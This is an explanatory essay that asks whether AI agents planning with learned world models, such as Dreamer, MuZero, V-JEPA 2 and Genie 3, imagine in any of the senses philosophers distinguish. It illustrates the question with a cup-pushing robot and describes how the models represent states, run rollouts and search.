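# Whether AI Systems That Plan With Learned World Models Have Imagination

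## What imagining is and what a planning AI system does

Some AI systems learn a *world model*, which predicts how their surroundings will respond to actions, and use its predictions to try out actions before taking any. Engineers commonly call this process "imagination", and philosophers disagree about whether the word applies. Their disagreement is partly about machines, but much of it is about how to define imagination, which philosophers disputed well before any machine was a candidate for having it.

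Engineers use the word "imagine" casually and widely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes agents that "imagine future rollouts" and calls the world model an internal simulator. *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence* (Gan, 2025) describes a vision system whose designers say it imagines whether an object would serve as a chair. The program builds a three-dimensional copy of the object, drops a simulated human figure onto it, and labels the object a chair if the figure comes to rest sitting. Its designers wrote most of its rules by hand, whereas a world model learns them from data. Gan thinks the program's process resembles human imagining because both put actual objects into hypothetical situations. But people do not usually credit such a program with understanding or consciousness, and Gan leaves open whether "imagination" is more than a metaphor for what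 it does.

### Three senses of one word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, last revised January 2026) defines imagining as representing something "without aiming at things as they actually, presently, and subjectively are". A person can imagine a possibility that is not actual, a time other than the present, or someone else's point of view. Imagining differs from believing, desiring and anticipating because a person can imagine a scene without taking it to be true, wanting it or expecting it.

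This definition is broad, and forecasts fit it a little awkwardly. Someone who predicts rain for tomorrow represents a time other than the present, but is trying to get it right. Whether that counts as imagining depends on how many of the three departures are necessary, which the short formula leaves open. This matters for machines because training pushes a world model's predictions towards what really happens. Amy Kind and Peter Kung, whose terms the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, separate "transcendent" uses of imagination, which let people escape the world as it is, from "instructive" uses, which let them learn about it. Planning is an instructive use. Stein (2024), in *Taking the Heterogeneity (and Unity) of Imagination Seriously*, reports that philosophers typically treat the transcendent use as the default and the instructive one as a special case, and argues that they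 have drawn the contrast in the wrong place. If Stein is right, simulating only to get things right doesn't by itself disqualify a system from having imagination.

*The Meanings of "Imagine" Part I* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) distinguishes three meanings of "imagine," and this distinction is the most useful one for sorting out the dispute.

*Attitude imagining* is entertaining an idea without taking it to be true. A reader of a detective novel accepts, for the purposes of the story, that the butler poisoned the colonel, but does not believe that a real poisoning took place.

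*Imagistic imagining* is representing something in a perception-like format, as in picturing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which this happens without the attitude of imagining. Someone sees a news alert that King's College is on fire and pictures the flames. She believes the alert, so she is imagining only in the imagistic sense. Whether people can also entertain a fiction without any imagery is more controversial.

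*Constructive imagining* is the process of putting together a representation of a scene or event. For example, someone working out whether a sofa will fit in a room might imagine it there, turn it to face the window, then remember the radiator and start again. Van Leeuwen says the underlying capacity must generate novel representations that go "well beyond what's prompted by one's immediate environment".

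These are senses of a word, and Stein points out that this is a different claim from saying that imagination comes in three species. A river bank and a savings bank share a word, but they are not species of one kind of thing, as oak and ash are species of tree. If "imagine" works like "bank", then an engineer who says that a robot imagines and a philosopher who denies it could both be right and learn nothing from each other, because they would be using the word in different senses.

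Many philosophers doubt that a single faculty lies behind all of this. In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rates as perhaps the most influential contemporary book on the subject, Kendall Walton describes several ways in which imaginings vary. He then asks whether it is time to spell out what they share, and answers, "Yes, if we can. But I can't." He relies instead on an intuitive understanding, which he considers good enough for his purposes.

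Stein sorts the doubts into four. There may be no single capacity at work in the various cases, or no single type of mental state. The word may be ambiguous beyond repair. Or the one description that everybody can accept, representing things independently of what is presently actual, may cover so much that it stops marking anything off. This last worry bites hardest on machines. Some theories of perception hold that ordinary seeing is already partly prediction, and on those theories seeing threatens to fall under the description too. A robot that meets a standard this loose has not met much of a standard. (Stein does not conclude that the subject is a muddle, and finds in Aristotle and Hegel ways for quite different activities to form one connected series.)

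Some theories still try to unify the field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft treat imagining as recreating other mental states; Peter Langland-Hassan breaks attitude imagining down into ordinary beliefs, desires and intentions; Kind treats imagistic imagining as a skill; and Bence Nanay would drop "imagination" from the science of the mind and keep "mental imagery". Nicholas Wiltsher takes imagination to be a process, a particular way of moving from one mental state to another. His proposal looks the easiest to compare with a computer program, whose steps anyone with access can inspect. However, the states Wiltsher has in mind include beliefs and desires, and a program would need something to stand in for them.

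### A robot, a cup and a tray

Suppose a robot must move a cup across a table to a tray. It gains 10 points if the cup reaches the tray and loses 20 if the cup falls, and these are the only two outcomes. The robot can give the cup one fast push, which has no penalty and makes the cup fall with probability 0.3. Or it can give two slow pushes, which have a penalty of 1 point each and make the cup fall with probability 0.05 overall.

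The vocabulary for describing such a robot comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how a program can learn to act by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the standard definitions. The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, here the robot's control program, and its *environment* is everything it has to deal with. The *state* is the information the agent has about the current situation, such as where the cup and the gripper are. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as a slow push. The *reward* is a single number that the agent receives at each step and that defines its goal. In the example, the rewards are the points (plus 10, minus 20 and minus 1).

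A *policy* is the rule or network that turns the current situation into an action. It can be as simple as a lookup table with the entry "cup at the start, push slowly", or involve a long computation. Sutton and Barto also distinguish the reward for a step from the *value* of a state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. A first slow push brings a reward of minus 1 but, if all goes well, leaves the cup in a good place, so an agent that considered only immediate rewards would never make that push.

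Nothing so far requires a world model. Engineers can train a *model-free agent* without giving it a world model or explicitly teaching it one. The agent pushes real cups, collects real points and adjusts its policy, which may work very well after enough mistakes. Sutton and Barto describe this kind of trial-and-error learning as almost the opposite of planning.

A world model takes in a state and an action and predicts the next state and, in Sutton and Barto's version, the next reward. In the usual notation it estimates

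p(s′, r | s, a),

the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r, given that the agent takes action a in state s. For the fast push, an accurate model assigns probability 0.3 to "cup on the floor, minus 20" and 0.7 to "cup on the tray, plus 10". A model that lists every outcome with its probability, as this one does, is a *distribution model*. A *sample model* produces one outcome each time it runs, and produces the likelier outcomes more often. Ten runs on the fast push would show a fallen cup about three times. The sample model is the closer of the two to what people ordinarily call imagining an event, since each run yields one definite episode.

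The figures 0.3 and 0.05 are facts about the cup, the table and the gripper, and the robot does not start out with them. Its world model has to estimate them from earlier pushes and may get them wrong.

A real robot receives camera images rather than tidy facts such as "cup near the edge". In the design that Oh describes, an encoder combines the current image with a running memory of earlier images and actions, and compresses them into a *latent state*, a compact internal code that keeps only what matters for the task. A dynamics component then predicts the next latent state. A decoder can turn a latent state back into a picture, but it is there for training and human inspection. The simulation can run on latent states alone, so the robot can simulate a fallen cup without producing a picture of one. This matters to anyone who thinks imagining means picturing.

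The system can feed each predicted state back into the model with another action. This produces a *rollout*, a sequence of simulated steps during which the robot does not move. For the slow option, the rollout might be a push that moves the cup halfway, then a second push that moves it onto the tray. According to Sutton and Barto, the term comes from backgammon, where programs estimated the value of a position by playing it out to the end many times with random dice rolls. Oh uses "trajectory" only for a sequence of steps that actually happened.

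Oh also warns that researchers use "world model" inconsistently. Traditionally, it meant an explicit model of this kind, which a program can run forward step by step. More recently, some have extended it to any internal representation that captures predictive regularities, even without a separate simulator. The older sense is the better starting point because the simulation is explicit, so there is no dispute about whether it exists.

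### When the simulating happens

Sutton and Barto informally define planning as deciding what to do by "considering possible future situations before they are actually experienced". This could also pass for a definition of imagination. But a system can plan in this way at two quite different times.

In *decision-time planning*, the robot faces the cup, runs rollouts of the fast push and the slow pushes, compares their points, and acts. It typically then discards the results and plans again for the next cup. In *background planning*, the robot runs the simulations earlier to train its policy. When a cup arrives, the policy selects an action directly from the state, without running a simulation. Decision-time planning suits chess, where a program may have seconds for each move and can look dozens of moves ahead. Background planning suits tasks in which the agent has to react at once. A system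 can do both.

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same split in engineers' terms: one class of methods "amortizes imagination into a parametric policy during training", and another searches for a good action when it needs to act. Taken literally, the phrase implies that a robot of the first class did all its imagining in training and does none while it pushes the cup. So to ask whether a robot imagines, we have to specify a time. Similarly, the fact that a person practised a speech in front of the mirror last night does not mean they are imagining anything while giving it today.

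*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes decision-time planning in which the simulated steps are pictures. The researchers trained a single network to propose actions and generate an image of each action's result, so that it could propose the next action from that image. One test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the board unsolvable. After training on boards with two boxes, the network solved 40 percent of boards with four, while seeing the real board only once every five moves. A second version, trained from the same base network on the same tasks but without generating images between actions, solved 2 percent.

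Something other than the content of the images could have caused that gap, such as the extra computation needed to generate them, so the researchers altered the images while the network planned. When they substituted blank grey frames, success fell to 1 percent, which showed that the network was using the images' content. True pictures of each outcome raised success above its usual level, but only to 43 percent, so the network's own Sokoban pictures were already nearly as useful as perfect ones. Their usefulness declined over longer plans, and the network solved 19 percent of puzzles when it had to plan with no intermediate sight of the real board. These success rates don't establish whether using a generated picture in this way amounts to picturing something.

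### Craik's small-scale model

The idea that thinking works by modelling is older than the field of AI. The Scottish psychologist Craik (1943) proposed it in *The Nature of Explanation*. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will hold without building it, by translating the situation into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into a claim about the bridge. Craik saw the same three steps in machines of the day, such as Kelvin's tide predictor, which used pulleys and levers to combine oscillations and reproduce the rise and fall of the sea. Craik wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of outside reality "and of its own possible actions" in its head can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them", and react to situations before they arise.

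Craik's description includes the organism's own actions, which makes it a forerunner of the cup robot as well as of the weather forecast. He also wrote that a model "need not resemble the real object pictorially". The tide predictor looks nothing like a tide, but it shares the tide's structure of relations. A latent state, if it works, is useful for the same reason. Craik also gave a caution that people who build world models will recognise, which is that a working model is bound to break down somewhere because it differs from the process it imitates.

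But Craik offered this as a hypothesis about thought in general, not imagination in particular, and extended it in a more restricted form to animals. Someone could accept all of it and conclude that the cup robot thinks a little, without deciding whether it imagines.

AI researchers took up the approach early and then lost interest in it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces this history from SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about a hand-built world of toy blocks, to the late 1980s, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave up on internal models and declared that "the world is its own best model". Hand-built models did not work in realistic settings. Interest returned with neural networks that learn their models from experience, and researchers began using the vocabulary of imagination to describe them.

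### Which sense, and which part

In *Can AI imagine?*, Stuart finds a rough machine counterpart for each of three examples of human imagining, but does not expect this to change anyone's mind. Stuart suggests that imagination is an "essentially contested" concept, like art or democracy. People could agree on a full list of definitions and still disagree about whether a given machine satisfies any of them, because they care about different things. That may well be true of the word "imagination", but it is less obviously true of the processes that make up imagining. People can find out whether a program runs simulations while it is choosing, or whether anything in it keeps a simulated fall separate from a real one, without first agreeing on what matters about imagination.

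Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether AI engages in processes "relevantly like what humans undergo when they imagine". This is a good way to put the question if "relevantly" is defined, and the answer is different for each of the three senses.

Before the robot moves, its world model produces a state in which the cup lies in pieces on the floor. The constructive sense of imagination concerns the encoder, dynamics and rollout that produced this state, and the open issue is how far they can go beyond the pushes and falls the robot has already experienced. The attitude sense also requires the system to keep this state separate from the facts, so that the robot does not act as if the cup were already broken. The imagistic sense concerns the format of the latent state or of any picture the decoder makes from it, and some philosophers would also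 require an experience of seeing the pieces. People also imagine alternatives to past events. After breaking a cup, they ask whether that same cup would have survived a slower push. This is a different question from what the next push will do, and a model that can compute an answer to one may be unable to do so for the other.

The question "Do these systems imagine?" is therefore too broad to answer as it stands. To be answerable, it needs to specify a sense of "imagine" and the part of the system that would have to satisfy it.

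## How a learned model represents scenes that are not present

When the cup robot's world model simulates a fall, the real cup is still standing on the table, so neither a fallen cup nor a camera image of one caused the simulated state. In a learned world model, training makes that state represent a fallen cup, and some training methods tie simulated states to scenes much more tightly than others.

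### Two ways for Dreamer to reach a state

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model and train a policy inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third generation, whose world model is a *recurrent state-space model*. The model's state at time t has two parts. The first part, hₜ, is a running memory, which the network computes from the previous step alone:

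hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ₋₁ is the last action and zₜ₋₁ is the second part of the previous state. For the cup robot, hₜ might encode that the cup stood near the edge and that the gripper has just pushed it fast. It does not yet include the result of the push.

The second part, zₜ, supplies the outcome, and the model has two ways of getting it. If there is a camera image xₜ, an encoder combines the image with the memory:

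zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

If there is no image, a dynamics predictor works from the memory alone:

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The sign ~ means that the model draws a sample from a probability distribution. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) calls the encoder's distribution the *posterior* and the predictor's the *prior*. Both range over the same codes. A code is a row of categorical variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. Nobody decides in advance what the values mean.

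Three more networks read the combined state. One predicts the reward rₜ, one predicts cₜ, which records whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the camera image. Training then adjusts all of these networks together to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The prediction loss is

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ).

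It is large when the state makes the actual image, reward or continuation look improbable. Its first term is the one that matters most here, because it forces the state to carry enough information to redraw the scene. The other two losses pull the prior and the posterior together:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical, and its unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The notation sg ("stop gradient") marks a term that training holds fixed. L_dyn therefore moves the prior towards the posterior, which trains the predictor to produce the encoder's code without the image. L_rep moves the posterior towards the prior at a tenth of the weight, which trains the encoder to favour codes that are easier to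 predict.

Suppose the code were a single dial with two settings, one for an upright cup and one for a fallen cup. After a fast push, a well-trained prior gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the image shows a fallen cup and the encoder puts 0.99 on "fallen", the divergence is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.3) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.7) ≈ 1.14 nats.

If the cup stays upright, the divergence is only about 0.31 nats. More training will not eliminate these divergences, because the memory does not contain the outcome of the push, so the prior can at best give each outcome the correct probability. The max(1, …) in both formulas makes training ignore any divergence below 1 nat. Hafner and colleagues added it to prevent a degenerate solution in which the code is trivially easy to predict because it contains no information about the image.

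A rollout starts from the encoded state of a real scene, and from then on every ẑ comes from the prior. Dreamer's policy network (the *actor*) and its value network (the *critic*) take the pair sₜ = {hₜ, zₜ} as their input in either case:

actor: aₜ ~ π(aₜ | sₜ)  critic: v(Rₜ | sₜ)

Rₜ is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The actor processes the state with the same weights whether the state's second part came from the encoder or the predictor. It learns only from simulated states, then chooses real actions from encoded ones. This would fail if the two kinds of state were not close to interchangeable, but Dreamer performs well on more than 150 tasks.

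Much of a scene can be decoded from Dreamer's simulated states. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images from a video it had not trained on, along with all the actions in the video, and it predicted the next 45 frames of a maze or a four-legged robot without seeing any more images. The states retain the scene because, as *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, the reconstruction loss makes all information about an observation pass through the hidden state. Small details tend to be lost, since a ball of a few pixels adds little to the error over a whole image, even if the game depends on it.

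The scene content in Dreamer's state also contributes to its performance. An earlier version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 14 tasks that prevented either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping the state. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction error, so the agent benefits from a state that can be used to reconstruct the scene, even though it is rewarded only for points.

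### MuZero and the missing scene

DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, does without the picture. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three connected functions, which in words are:

s⁰ = represent(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = dynamics(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = predict(sᵏ)

MuZero learns three functions. The first turns the observations so far into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. Training unrolls the model for five steps and penalises errors in the reward, value and policy, as well as large network weights. It does not penalise errors in reconstructing the image. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero can therefore learn any internal version of the game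 that works well for planning. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had, and set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari games.

The theory behind this design is *value equivalence*, which He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain and then test. Take a set of policies Π and a set of value functions V. In the simplest, one-step case, a model is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy in Π and every function v in V,

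E_model[r + γv(s′)] = E_real[r + γv(s′)],

where E is an average over what might happen under that policy and γ is a discount on later rewards. The model's next states can be anything at all, provided that the averages come out right. A fast push of the cup earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. A model that predicted one definite outcome worth exactly 1 point would get that push right. But no cup ever ends up in such an outcome, since a cup on the tray is worth 10 points and a cup on the floor costs 20. The original MuZero has a deterministic dynamics function, with one successor for each state and action, so the example is less far-fetched than it looks.

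The requirement gets stricter as the two sets grow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the class of value-equivalent models shrinks until, in the limit, only the true dynamics remain. An agent that had to serve many different goals would therefore need to model most of the world, far more than an agent concerned only with the score of a single game.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training as aiming at value equivalence, but this training does not guarantee reaching it. He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control problems and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the learned model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned. The errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew with length, even for the agent's usual behaviour and within the number of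 steps covered in training. They were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose, so the model is reliable mainly for behaviour close to the agent's own. When He and colleagues removed the learned policy that normally steers MuZero's search, planning with the model failed completely on Breakout and on one of the control problems.

Researchers have tested whether the hidden states contain a scene by training decoders to reconstruct it. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) did this for two board games and three Atari games. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed mostly accurate for a few simulated moves but were blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects, such as the ball in Pong and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, were smeared or wrong. However, the decoder's errors also shaped the hidden states during training, so the decoded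 images show what MuZero's states can hold, which may be more than they hold when MuZero is trained without a decoder.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, avoided this problem by blocking the decoder's errors from reaching the hidden states. In a game called Chaser, they could decode the character's exact position from the state that encoded the current frame, but not from the state five simulated steps later. This comparison is based on a few pictures from two games, but a second result supports it. When they trained MuZero with a reconstruction loss, its model kept track of the character, and its average score on unfamiliar levels of 16 games rose from 0.50 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The lost details were apparently useful for playing, and training on rewards alone had not been enough for the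 model to learn them.

MuZero also differs from Dreamer in having nothing like L_dyn. Like Dreamer, it applies the same prediction function to encoded and simulated states, but its original loss never requires the simulated state after a push to match the encoding of the real scene after that push. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that the two often diverge.

### Predicting embeddings and generating video

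Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, still ties its representations to perception but does not generate images. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", a design proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a network uses to encode an input, much like a latent state. *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* explains the design as a way to avoid modelling unpredictable noise. A model that has to redraw the image will spend some of its capacity on whether a leaf outside the window flutters left or right, which makes no difference to the cup.

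V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the embeddings of large blanked-out parts of videos. The target embeddings come from a slowly changing copy of its own encoder, which helps prevent the encoder from making prediction trivial by giving every video the same embedding. Meta used over a million hours of video for this stage, then trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of robot footage to predict the next embedding from the current one and an action. To pick up a cup, the robot searches for actions whose predicted embedding is close to that of a photograph of the goal.

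None of these steps produces an image, so viewing a simulated state requires training a separate decoder, which can recover only what the embedding kept. The robot's success at reaching and grasping suggests that the embedding includes the rough positions of the arm and the objects. It need not include fine texture or any estimate of reward or value, so a predicted embedding can place the cup at the edge of the table without representing whether that is bad.

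Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates video that a user can explore. It starts from a text prompt and produces each new frame in response to the user's movements. Its output is already a picture, so nothing needs to be decoded. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) classes Genie 3 as a "renderer", a model that produces what a viewer would see without explicitly representing three-dimensional structure. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive between them. World Labs builds competing models, though it puts one of its own in the same class. A model without explicit geometry could still have learned some geometry implicitly.

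When the user turns away from an object, such as a cup, the frame no longer shows it. The model can show the cup again when the user turns back only by using its memory of earlier frames, which Google DeepMind says extends about a minute.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested how consistent such worlds remain when a person acts in them. Its model, Dreamer 4, replaces the recurrent memory with a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, which draws on the last 9.6 seconds of encoded video. A player used a mouse and keyboard to try 16 tasks inside generated video of the game Minecraft, including building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. The player could complete 14 of the tasks in Dreamer 4, but only 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model with a memory of 1.6 seconds. After the player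 had placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in large structures that nobody had built, presumably because more building usually follows in recorded games. Genie 3 was not tested because it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, but Hafner and colleagues think models of its kind still have trouble simulating the precise physics of objects.

### Good predictions from an impossible map

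The self-building wall looks like a wall, and each frame plausibly follows the one before, but no consistent set of rules connects the frames. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) devised a way to test for this inconsistency when there are no pictures to inspect.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each turn is an action and each intersection is a state, so a network that has learned the directions ought to have learned the streets. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, which by the usual measure meant that they had. The researchers then tested the networks for consistency. If two routes end at the same intersection, the same continuations should be legal after both, and if they end at different intersections, some continuation should be legal after only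 one of them. The networks often failed these tests. The street map implied by their outputs contained roads that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over other roads, and their navigation got much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours.

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that accurately predicted the positions of planets. They then fine-tuned it to output the forces acting on the planets. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed depending on which solar systems they used.

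These networks learned from recorded sequences and never acted. MuZero learns from the consequences of its own choices, but He and colleagues found the same pattern, with good predictions on familiar paths and poor ones elsewhere. This suggests that learning by acting does not ensure a more coherent model. An accurate rollout of a habitual action is therefore weak evidence that the model represents one consistent scene, and unusual actions make a better test.

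Imagination should not require a correct model, though. Hamrick (2019), in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*, points out that some human mental simulations are slow, noisy and incomplete, and get the dynamics systematically wrong. A person who pictures a street running the wrong way is still picturing a street. The Manhattan networks have a more serious problem, because no possible city fits everything they predict, but people's imagined cities might fail Vafa's test too.

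### Whether a simulated state recreates a perceived one

In 2002, Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft proposed that imagining is recreating other mental states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, someone who visualises the Statue of Liberty simulates seeing it, and someone who imagines being in New York simulates believing they are there. Currie and Ravenscroft also propose that desire has an imaginative counterpart. They distinguish this recreative capacity from creative imagination, which combines ideas in unexpected ways. Nicholas Wiltsher objects that the theory therefore leaves out some of the most imaginative things people do.

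Dreamer looks like a deliberate implementation of the narrower capacity. Its dynamics loss trains the predictor to produce, without seeing an image, the state that the encoder would produce from that image. The actor and critic then process this state as they would process one from a perceived scene. The same function f updates the memory after both real and simulated pushes. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich have suggested something similar about people. According to their "single code" hypothesis, imaginings and beliefs share a format, which is why similar inferences apply to both. In an experiment by Alan Leslie, children held a pretend tea party with empty cups. When one cup tipped over, they treated that cup as empty and the others as full.

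Currie and Ravenscroft's account does not fit Dreamer perfectly, because they think imagination can recreate either perception or belief, and Dreamer uses a single state for both. The posterior is like perception because it depends on the current image. It is also like belief because it carries information, through hₜ, about things that are out of view. Dreamer therefore has no separate mechanisms for simulating seeing the broken cup and simulating believing that the cup is broken.

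V-JEPA 2 also fits the perceptual half of the theory, since its training targets are its own encoder's outputs. Genie 3 fits less well, although its pictures are vivid. It recreates what a perceiver would look at, but a user or another program does the looking, so on a recreative theory it is closer to painting a scene than to visualising one.

MuZero is the hard case. If its simulated state after a fast push carries only the information "worth about 1 point, and better not to do this", it does not represent the cup, and it is unclear what scene it could recreate. A person in a similar condition would sense how good or bad things were going to be without knowing what was going to happen. Hamrick anticipated this in 2019, observing that states shaped by reward may be useful for planning without being useful for predicting observations. If such a state recreates anything, it is probably closest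 to the counterpart of desire in Currie and Ravenscroft's scheme.

How much of a scene MuZero's states preserve depends on the game. In Go, the value of a position depends on where almost all the stones are, so a state that predicts value well has to preserve most of the board, and the decoded boards are consistent with that. In Chaser, the character's position faded within five steps. MuZero is more accurately described as representing scenes to the extent that the score requires than as never representing them.

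Dreamer easily meets the theory's standard for imagination, but this also creates a problem for the theory, because a car's navigation system meets the same standard. When the car enters a tunnel and loses its satellite signal, the system estimates the car's position from its speed and direction. The estimate has the same format as a satellite fix, and the route planner uses it in the same way. The theory therefore implies that the navigation system is imagining where the car is.

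A defender of Currie and Ravenscroft can reply that a satellite fix is not a perception or a belief, so the estimate that replaces it recreates nothing mental. This seems right, but it means that Dreamer's simulated states count as imaginings only if its encoded states count as perceptions or beliefs, and no measurement of the simulation could settle whether they do.

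## How simulated action is used for choosing and for learning

A world model can represent a fallen cup in detail without determining which push the robot should make. As Hamrick points out, a program also needs a planning method to turn the model's predictions into actions. Decision-time methods run simulations just before each action, and background methods run them earlier to train a policy.

### Choosing between two pushes

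In decision-time planning, the program proposes some actions, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, scores the predicted outcomes, and takes the action whose predicted outcome scored best. Then it observes what happened and starts again.

The cup robot's score for an option is the number of points it can expect on average:

Fast push: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Two slow pushes: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 2 = 6.5

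So the robot pushes slowly. After the first push it looks at the cup again and makes a new plan, because the cup may have slid further than the model predicted. Engineers call this method *model-predictive control*. The program plans a whole sequence of actions, carries out only the beginning, and then replans from the real state that results.

The calculation above needs a distribution model, which lists the probabilities. A robot with a sample model has to estimate the averages from rollouts, and its estimates can easily be wrong if it runs only a few. A successful fast push scores 10 points, while two successful slow pushes score 8. If the robot simulates each option once, the fast push looks better whenever its rollout succeeds, and also in the rare case where both rollouts end in a fall (−20 against −22). The robot therefore chooses wrongly with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715.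 This probability drops to about 0.41 with three rollouts of each option and about 0.10 with ten. The model's probabilities are exactly right, so these mistakes come only from running it too few times. A person who pictured each option once and chose whichever went better would usually make the same mistake.

The simplest way to combine rollouts that Hamrick describes is to pick the single one with the highest reward. This works if each action has only one possible outcome, but the cup robot would nearly always choose a lucky fast push, since no slow rollout can score 10. It has to average the rewards of all the rollouts that begin with the same action. Even then, more rollouts help only if the model is accurate, because averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct the model's errors.

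### Searching through longer plans

A robot choosing among five actions at each step has almost ten million possible ten-step plans, so it needs a way to decide which ones to simulate.

*Trajectory optimisation* starts with a random plan and improves it. Suppose the robot can vary the force and direction of every push. The program picks pushes at random, predicts the total reward, and works out how that total would change if each push were slightly harder or softer. When the world model is a neural network, the program can calculate all these effects at once by tracing the predicted reward back through the network. It then adjusts every push slightly to increase the predicted reward, and repeats. The method suits continuous movements, but it can get stuck on a plan that is better than all similar plans but worse than a very different one.

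*Monte Carlo tree search* suits tasks with separate moves, such as board games. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe how MuZero does it:

1. The search starts from the encoded state of the real position and follows moves it has already simulated until it reaches one it has not yet tried.
2. The dynamics function predicts the reward and the next state for that move, and the search adds the new state to its tree. The prediction function estimates the value of the state and suggests which moves to try from there.
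3. The search passes this estimate back to the starting position. For every move along the path, it updates the average return, Q, and the number of visits, N.

MuZero repeats these steps a fixed number of times, such as 50 in the Atari games and 150 in Go on a small board. It then picks a real move at random, favouring those it visited most. In the first step, the search follows whichever move has the highest score. In simplified form, the score is

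Q(s, a) + c × π(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learned policy gives to move a in state s, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts visits to the move, and c is a constant. At first the second term dominates, so the search favors moves to which the policy gives high probability. As a move is visited more, that term shrinks and the returns found by the search matter more. Most simulations therefore go to promising moves, but the search occasionally tries moves it has rarely visited.

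Search also influences the policy, because MuZero trains its policy to predict the search's visit counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that search produces better training targets and that training on them improves the next search.

### The imagination agents of 2017

DeepMind researchers did much to bring the word "imagination" into the field with two agents they presented in 2017. Both agents learned how to use their rollouts.

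*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent designed to avoid a known weakness of planning, in which a learned model's errors build up over a rollout and make the planner too optimistic. For each available action, the agent simulates taking that action and then a few more steps chosen by a small network that imitates its own behaviour. Another network compresses each whole rollout, including the predicted images and rewards, into a summary. The policy receives these summaries along with the real image. It does not have to pick the action with the best predicted reward, and it can learn to ignore a rollout altogether.

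Weber and colleagues tested the agent on Sokoban puzzles with four boxes, generating a new puzzle each time. It solved 85 percent with rollouts of five steps and more than 90 percent with rollouts of 15. Five steps are only about a tenth of a typical solution, but they are enough to reveal that a box is about to get stuck against a wall. A standard model-free agent solved under 60 percent, and a larger one solved 70 percent. The researchers also built a control agent with the same architecture and amount of computation, but replaced its world model with one that returned the current image. The control agent did far worse than the original, so the simulated content was responsible for much of the gain.

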